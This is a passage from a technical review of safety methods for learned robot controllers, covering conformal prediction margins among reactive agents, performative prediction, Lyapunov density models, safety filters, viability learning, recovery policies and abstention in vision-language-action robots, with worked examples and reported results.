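The method works only for static obstacles. A chair stays where it is whatever the robot does, so the worst position in a given room is the same under every policy. A person's path depends on how the robot moves, so a worst case would have to include every reaction to every possible policy. The safety margin could then be so large that the robot never moves.

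### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit let the margin and the reactions adjust to each other. They start the robot with no margin, record its encounters, and use conformal prediction to compute a new margin from the errors. They repeat this with each new margin until it hardly changes. The latest data then come from nearly the same policy as the one the engineer will deploy, so they are again exchangeable with the data from deployment.

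In the corridor, a robot that keeps a margin of q metres needs a margin of 0.42 + 0.5q metres. The successive margins are 0.42, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.79 m, and they settle at 0.84 m because each increase is half the one before. If people's reactions added 1.1 m to the required margin for each metre kept, instead of 0.5 m, the increases would grow and the margin would never settle.

Binny and Dixit's convergence condition generalises this. They measure the difference between two distributions of trajectories by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the trajectories of one distribution to turn it into the other. The condition uses two constants:

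- L₁ limits how much the calibrated margin can change per unit of change in the trajectories.
- L₂ limits how much the trajectories can change per unit of change in the margin.

One round of calibration and deployment then multiplies the distance between any two starting distributions by at most L₁ × L₂. If this product is below 1, the round is a *contraction*, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated rounds converge from any starting distribution to a single distribution that another round leaves unchanged. The product plays the same role as the ratio θ that Cheng and Boots identified for DAgger.

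Both constants can be hard to justify. L₂ may not exist if a small change in the margin makes the robot pass a person on the left instead of the right. L₁ requires the errors to be spread smoothly around the quantile. If 9.9% of encounters have an error of 1 m and the rest have none, the 90% margin is 0. If that share rises to 10.1%, the margin jumps to 1 m, although the trajectories have barely changed.

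In the simulations, robots crossed a circle towards goals on the far side. With two robots, only one used a margin, and up to 15% of positions were allowed outside it. With three robots, all used a margin, and the limit was 10%. Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Margin | Two robots: outside margin | Collisions | Success | Three robots: outside margin | Collisions | Success |
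|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was too cautious with two robots and far too optimistic with three. The two robots sometimes blocked each other. Recalibrating corrected both errors using the same total amount of calibration data. With three robots, however, it still slightly exceeded the limit unless the predictor was also retrained.

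The guarantee applies only once the process has converged. In the two-robot test, 42.5% of runs in the initial round ended in a collision because the robot had no margin yet. The collision rate fell to 0% in the next round, then rose to 6.5% when the margin shrank too far.

A margin that has stopped changing may start changing again. With three robots, the process met its stopping rule after about four rounds. When Binny and Dixit let it continue without retraining the predictor, the margins began to oscillate by increasing amounts. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable, so the contraction condition probably didn't hold there.

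They limit such swings by moving only part of the way to each new margin. Suppose people's reactions reduce the margin needed by 1.5 m for each metre added. Moving 90% of the way multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −1.25 each round, so the margin overshoots further every time. Moving 20% of the way multiplies it by 0.5, so the margin settles at the fixed point. The real swings were also strongest with the least smoothing. Smoothing can't help when reactions increase the margin needed by more than 1 m for each metre added, because every step leads away from the fixed point.

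### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general theory of this problem, *performative prediction*, in 2020, and Binny and Dixit adapt it to conformal prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if drivers avoid a road because heavy traffic is forecast there, the forecast turns out to be wrong.

The theory distinguishes two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that appear once people use it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. Repeated retraining is meant to reach a stable model, and under suitable conditions it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. But a stable model isn't always optimal. For example, a traffic forecast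 could be accurate and stable while sending everyone along a slow route.

Stability restores a safety margin's statistical guarantee, but it doesn't ensure good behaviour. Two robots could settle into valid margins and still wait for each other at every doorway. The theory's usual results also concern where retraining ends up, but a robot among people has to be safe in every round before that.

### Enlarging the margin before each update

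Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for each round. They start with a margin large enough to be safe and reduce it only as far as the next policy's effect on other people allows:

1. Plan a sequence of actions with the current margin r, and run it many times among the other agents.
2. Calculate the conformal quantile q of the prediction errors in these runs.
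3. Set the next margin to at least q + β × (change in actions), where β limits how far the others' paths can shift per unit of change in the robot's actions.
4. Plan with the new margin, and repeat.

The quantile q is valid for the old actions. If the new actions can shift a person's path by at most 0.2 m, no prediction error can grow by more than 0.2 m, so q + 0.2 m is valid for the new actions. This is *adversarially robust* conformal prediction, which protects against any disturbance up to a given size.

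Step 3 is circular, because the change in actions depends on the new margin. One solution is to search for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality, planning again for each candidate. A cheaper one assumes that the actions change by at most L per metre of margin. With κ = β × L, the new margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|.

If q is below r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). If q is above r, it is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1. In a simulation of one drone flying among five others, the margin r started at 8 m, κ was 0.6 and the first q was 1.31 m, so the next margin was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1 m.

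The extra allowance disappears once the policy stops changing, since r′ = r then gives r = q. A cautious choice of κ therefore slows the process but doesn't enlarge the final margin. Convergence is guaranteed only if κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors shrink, so it wasn't guaranteed for the drones. The safety guarantee for each round doesn't depend on convergence.

In the other simulation, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, but the predictor does not account for this reaction. The target coverage was 90%, meaning that the pedestrian should stay within the margin in 90% of runs. The robust method met this target in every round while its margin shrank to about 0.78 m. When the margin was recalibrated without the extra allowance, coverage was near zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had settled. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54 m,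 and coverage stayed near zero.

The drone simulation is a weaker test of safety. Even the methods without the allowance avoided every collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and barely reacted to changes in the margin.

Each round's guarantee also has a confidence level, 95% in these tests. Over 20 rounds, the allowed failure probabilities add up to 100%, so nothing guarantees that every round is valid. To be 95% sure of all 20, an engineer would need 99.75% confidence in each, which takes more data or a larger margin. Even a valid round allows up to 10% of runs to break the safety limit.

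### Extension to feedback controllers

In this method, the robot plans its actions before each run and doesn't adjust them during it. In June 2026, the same researchers extended the method to feedback controllers in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers*. These controllers use a *control barrier function*, a function h that is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment, the controller changes the desired action as little as it can while keeping h from falling too fast, according to a learned dynamics model. The closer h is to 0, the more slowly it is allowed to fall. The paper also covers *control Lyapunov functions*, which play a similar role in keeping a system stable.

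Here the margin allows for the model's error instead of errors in predicting other agents. The update rule is the same, but β now limits how much the model's error along a run can grow when the controller changes.

In one experiment, a point moved through a maze of 17 round obstacles. The target was for the model's error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. The robust method achieved this in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for recalibrating without the allowance and 66.8% for calibrating once. All three methods still avoided every obstacle in every run. A broken guarantee removes the evidence for safety, but in this maze the controllers had enough slack to stay safe anyway. Calibrating once also worked well on an inverted pendulum. The clearest case of an invalid margin causing a violation is therefore still the constructed example with the reversed model.

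### Caution or known constants

The two answers for reactive surroundings depend on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast one quantity can change with another. Binny and Dixit's procedure runs without knowing them, but nobody can then tell in advance whether it will converge. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need numerical values, because β determines the margin. They derive it as

β = (a × A + b) × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1)).

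Here A is the most the robot's position can change per unit change in its actions. The constants a and b describe how strongly another agent's next position responds to the robot's position and to its action, respectively. The constant g is the factor by which a difference in the other agent's position can grow in one step. If g is above 1, β grows exponentially with the number of steps T, as errors do in unstable control.

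For the car and the pedestrian, the formula gives a β of at least 190, even if the two never come closer than 0.8 m. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s would then require an extra 19 m of margin, although the car could not move this pedestrian's path by more than 10 m in the 5 seconds simulated. Shifting the car's path by a metre in that time takes a velocity change of at least 0.2 m/s, so κ would be at least 38. The margin would then cover at most 1/39 of the distance to q in each round. In the experiment, the margin was close to its final value after three rounds, so the experiment must have used a much smaller constant than the theory can prove.

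Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data, by running the robot with several margins and taking the steepest change in behaviour between them. Under some conditions on the data, this lowers the confidence of the guarantee only slightly. But if the estimate is too low, the margin will be too small, without any warning. Collecting the data also means running the robot with small margins among people before anyone knows whether they are safe. For a road vehicle, the data would probably have to come from simulation, so the constants would describe simulated pedestrians rather than real ones.

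Worst-case calibration does not require such constants, so it is the better choice where the surroundings are static. It produces a larger margin, but good detection can reduce that margin. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of their 400 rooms to fine-tune the detector and the other 200 to calibrate it, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 rooms for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin was 0.93 m and the success rate was 76%.

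External shifts can be easier to handle because an engineer can sometimes observe their cause. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the behaviour of surrounding traffic depends on something measurable, such as its density. They train a generative model to produce calibration data for the density the car currently observes, and enlarge the margin to allow for the model's inaccuracy. This works as long as the car's plan doesn't affect how other people behave. If it does, two cars in equally dense traffic could need different margins because one drives more aggressively.

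## Keeping a deployed policy near the states its data cover

If a policy is reliable only in the states its data cover, an engineer can try to keep it in those states while it runs. An obvious method is to estimate how common each state and action is in the data and forbid the rare ones, but this can fail because a common action in a common state can still lead to a state where every available action is rare.

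### Why a check on the current state comes too late

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example on a line of numbered positions. In a small version of it, a robot starts at position 0 and earns reward for moving right. In the data, the robot either walked left to −3 and stayed there, or walked right to 3. Each of these six moves makes up 1/8 of the data, and so does staying at −3. The robot tried 100 different actions at position 3, which share the remaining 1/8 equally, so each makes up 1/800 of the data.

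Suppose a planner looks three steps ahead and rejects any plan that includes an action with a share below 1/10. Three moves to the right pass this check, so the robot takes the first one. From position 1, the next plan includes an action at position 3, where every action has a share below 1/10. The robot can no longer turn back, because the data contain no way back from position 1 or 2. A check on states alone would not flag position 3, since it makes up 1/8 of the data.

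Planning four steps ahead would solve this case, but not a case with a longer corridor. Kang and colleagues prove that every planning horizon is too short for some such case, even if the planner has the exact dynamics and data distribution.

### Scoring the whole future path

A *Lyapunov density model* scores an action by the least familiar point the system will have to pass through afterwards. Let P(s, a) be the density of a state-action pair in the data, and let E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), which is larger for rarer pairs. The score is

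G(s, a) = the smallest, over all choices of later actions, of the largest E on the path from (s, a).

In the example, moving left from 0 scores log 8, or 2.1, because the robot can stay at −3 indefinitely. Moving right scores log 800, or 6.7, because even the best path includes an action with a share of 1/800. A limit of log 10, or 2.3, therefore allows the left move and forbids the right one at the first step.

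The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to show that a system can stay near a resting point. They assign each state an energy that the controller can always keep from rising. G has the same property, since after any state-action pair, some next action has a G value no higher than that pair's. So after an action with G at most −log c, the system can continue forever without the density falling below c. This guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact G.

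Training starts with G = E and repeatedly applies the update

G(s, a) ← max(E(s, a), γ × smallest G(s′, a′) over next actions a′),

where s′ is the recorded next state. This is the same kind of recursion as in the hazard critic for offline learning, with unfamiliarity in place of violations. G does not depend on a task, so an engineer can use it to restrict any planner or policy.

How much of the well-covered region remains usable depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed G for a system that spirals outwards when left alone. With data from random actions, the system could stay in the well-covered region only very close to the centre. With data from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, most of the region remained usable. The noise matters too, because it varies the actions recorded in similar states. In the drifting-offset example, the expert recorded only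 one push at each offset, so a strict limit would forbid even the harmless learner with b = 0.09.

### How errors weaken the guarantee

In practice one neural network estimates the density and another estimates G. Even if both are perfect, discounting weakens the guarantee over time, because the density guaranteed after t steps is only c to the power γ^(−t). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the guaranteed density falls to 0.01 after 69 steps and to about 0.00000003 after 200.

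Without discounting, the guarantee doesn't fade in this way, but Kang and colleagues need another assumption, that G and E nearly coincide in all states reached after some number of steps K. If the density estimate is exact, the guaranteed log density then drops by about

R × K × ε/c,

where ε is the average error in fitting G and R describes how much the density can change along a path. (The paper defines R as the largest possible rise, but its proof needs the largest possible fall.) With R = 10, K = 10 and ε = 0.001, a limit of c = 0.1 still guarantees a density of 0.037. Loosening the limit to 0.01 reduces the guaranteed density to 0.0000005. A looser limit gives the policy more freedom, but it also relies on G in regions with less data.

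Kang and colleagues tested the method with a planner that used a learned dynamics model. The planner had to move a simulated hopping robot to a target, land a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and hold a simulated patient's blood glucose near a set level. They compared G with a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement between five dynamics models, and no limit. The unrestricted planner rarely succeeded. The planner restricted by G earned the most reward on all three tasks, both when each method used its best threshold and when rewards were summed over a range of thresholds.

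The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, reached its target with a medium one, and stood still with a strict one.

Two details of the set-up may favour G. The planner looked only one step ahead, where a plain density limit is at its weakest. When training G for the hopper and the spacecraft, the experimenters also labelled the points where runs ended early as very rare, which they apparently did not do for the plain density limit. These labels gave G information about failure as well as about how common states were in the data. G still did best in the glucose test, which didn't use them.

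Staying close to the data worked as a safety measure here because the recordings contained few failures. If they had contained many crashes, a policy could have stayed close to the data and still crashed.

### Filters that override the policy

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that it predicts will violate a constraint. As *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out, most filters leave the action unchanged until a measure of risk crosses a threshold.

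Many methods use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach an unsafe state based on how close it already is. For example, a robot might be allowed to approach a wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away.

Even a perfect filter of this kind can leave a policy far from its data. Suppose a filter that knows the true dynamics keeps the drifting offset at or below 0.9. The failing learner with b = 0.12 drifts outwards as before until step 19, when the filter first intervenes. From then on, the filter must apply a push of −0.09 at every step because the learner applies none. The constraint holds, but the machine stays at 0.9 indefinitely instead of staying near the line as intended.

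A filter learned from the same demonstrations would be worse off, because it would have to act at 0.9 without data from there. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, try to keep the system from getting that far. They train a barrier function to be positive in recorded safe states and negative in recorded unsafe ones. They also sample random actions in each safe state, predict the resulting states, and lower the function's value at those predicted states. Unfamiliar states then look less safe than recorded ones, so the filter tends to steer away from them.

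The table compares their filter with one trained without the extra step. The navigation figures are for a cloned policy that takes camera images as input. The Swimmer and Hopper figures are averages over five policies, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Measure | No filter | Ordinary learned filter | Conservative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: runs with a collision | 36% | 6% | 0% |
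| Navigation: goal reached | 98% | 68% | 86% |
| Swimmer: cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer: reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Hopper: cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

On Swimmer, the ordinary filter raised the cost by more than half. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that filtering shifted the visited states more there than on Hopper. An earlier filter, designed to avoid unfamiliar states, raised the average Swimmer cost to 5.1. The conservative filter did much better, but one of the five policies still exceeded the limit on both robots, and the method has no formal guarantee.

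Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a learned filter can fail to detect a danger. Their filter predicts the future with a dynamics model trained on images. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place, so a filter based on these predictions would allow the drive. The predicted state looks familiar, so checking it alone doesn't reveal the mistake. Seo and colleagues therefore measure how much several predictors disagree about the transition itself. They count a transition as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a conformally calibrated threshold, and train the filter to avoid such failures over the whole future path.

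### Learning which states are viable

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) estimate which states are feasible, which they call *viable*. They start with every state that does not itself violate the constraint, then repeatedly remove states from which no action leads to a state still in the set. For example, a state in which a car is certain to hit a wall in three steps is removed in the third round.

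With recorded data, a classifier estimates how likely the logged actions in a state were to lead safely to a state still in the set. The algorithm removes the state if this probability is below 10%, unless the log contains a long enough safe continuation. For deterministic dynamics, Wang and Zhang prove that no doomed state remains in the set if the classifier never overestimates the probability by 10 percentage points or more. But this has to hold in every state still in the set, including those without data to correct the classifier. In a test with a simulated car and a round obstacle, the method misclassified 0.42% of the doomed states as viable. The training data were spread across the whole area, so the test provides little evidence of how the method performs in unfamiliar states.

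At deployment, a cloned policy proposes an action, and two further classifiers each estimate the probability that it will lead safely to a viable state. If either estimate is below 0.99, the program considers ten candidates and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that one also falls below 0.99.

The average cost was within the limit of 10 on each of 17 DSRL tasks. Cost averaged about 0.4 per episode on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, though the stated aim was zero. The average driving reward was 0.58, compared with 0.71 for LSPC, whose average cost was slightly over the limit.

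A stricter filter can be less safe. On a task with a circling drone, raising the removal threshold from 10% to 20% kept the cost low, but at 30% the cost rose again and the reward fell further, plausibly because more proposed actions failed the test and the unchecked substitute replaced them more often. Across the eight robot tasks, always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost led to a higher cost than intervening only when the proposed action failed the test.

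### Recovery when the critic is unsure

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds a recovery policy to a robot that is still learning its task. A safety critic predicts the probability of a future violation and how much evidence supports that prediction. If the predicted risk is too high or there is too little evidence, the recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to a safer position. The recovery policy learned to do this from demonstrations in which people steered the robot away from near-failures by remote control, including 200 demonstrations for the hardware task.

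The hardware task was to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching the surrounding circuit board. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions on a real robot arm. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policies.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Unsafe events | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | 71% |
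| High predicted risk, standard critic | 35 | 68% |
| High predicted risk, SEVI's critic | 32 | 66% |
| High predicted risk or thin evidence (SEVI) | 15 | 83% |

Most of the improvement over the standard critic came from the evidence check. It also raised the success rate, so there was no trade-off between safety and success here. The benefit was smaller in simulation, where SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% on a block-removal task and by 13% on a nut-carrying task, compared with the standard critic.

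With new distractor objects and cable layouts, the critic recognised 57% of unsafe USB runs, down from 82%. A trained network produces the measure of evidence, so the measure isn't guaranteed to be low in every unfamiliar state. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before online training and kept them fixed while the task policy changed. They don't claim that the method prevents all violations.

### Declining to act

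A robot can also abstain when none of its options looks safe. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot generates several candidate actions by adding random noise to the policy's output and selects the best one. A separate network predicts whether this action will make the robot press too hard on something. If the network's score exceeds a conformally calibrated threshold, the robot doesn't act.

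Without abstention, 8.6% of the chosen actions were violations. The target was at most 5% of the actions carried out. Singh and colleagues repeatedly split their simulated data into training, calibration and test sets, with these results:

| Test conditions | Median violation rate | Splits that met the target | Share of decisions acted on | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
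| Higher temperature setting | 4.1% | 81% | 71% | 62% |
| Different objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| Spatial-reasoning tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% | 66% |
| More action noise | 8.7% | 34% | 84% | 59% |

Singh and colleagues say that the bound held under four shifts, but one of the four conditions they count appears to be the unshifted one. In the other three, the median stayed below 5%, although about a fifth of the splits exceeded it. The bound no longer held when the noise level rose to 0.25, outside the calibrated range of 0.02 to 0.20. The robot then acted more often than before, so it showed no visible sign of caution when abstention failed. Even a noise level of 0.21 pushed the median to 5.4%.

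The formal guarantee is also weaker than stated. The calibration limits the share of *all* decisions that are both carried out and unsafe. If that limit is 5% and the robot carries out 78% of decisions, up to 6.4% of the decisions it carries out can be unsafe.

Disagreement between the candidates would have taken less computation to use as a warning signal, but its correlation with violations was close to zero. It mostly reflected the amount of added noise, with which its correlation was 0.98. It became somewhat more informative when the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead of added noise.

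Singh and colleagues did not test abstention on a real robot, where a fallback policy would have to take over. Stopping may be harmless for an arm above a table, but not for a car on a motorway.

### Interventions change the states too

Every time a filter overrides the policy, it takes the system somewhere the policy would not have gone. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose filter steers it around an obstacle. The arm avoids the collision but leaves the path its demonstrations covered, and the policy may be unable to finish the task.

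As a remedy, Huang and colleagues spread the same number of demonstrations over several routes to the goal, such as paths curving left and right, instead of repeating one route. On a real arm, up to 90% of trials were then both safe and successful, compared with 0% for the ordinary policies. Huang and colleagues prove that adding such demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states met under the filter, provided the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones. Nobody can check this condition before deployment, because the states depend on the policy and the obstacles as well as the filter. The proof also treats the states as fixed, although retraining changes the policy and so can change the states.

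Another option is to train the policy to trigger the filter less often. *SAFTER* (2026) tested a reward for this in simulated navigation. The reward raised the success rate from 95.6% to 98.8% when the surroundings were close to those in training, but lowered it from 76.2% to 61.4% when they were very different, probably because the policy needed the filter's corrections there.

Engineers can also adjust the filter's threshold during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) reports up to seven times fewer violations on a simulated car task than with a fixed threshold. The car reached at most 30% fewer goals.

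The filter's training data also become outdated. Tabbara and Sibai describe the usual assumption that engineers will run the filter, label the states it leads to, retrain it, and repeat until the visited states stabilize. This applies DAgger's approach to the filter and has the same drawback, since trajectories collected with an unfinished filter may be unsafe.
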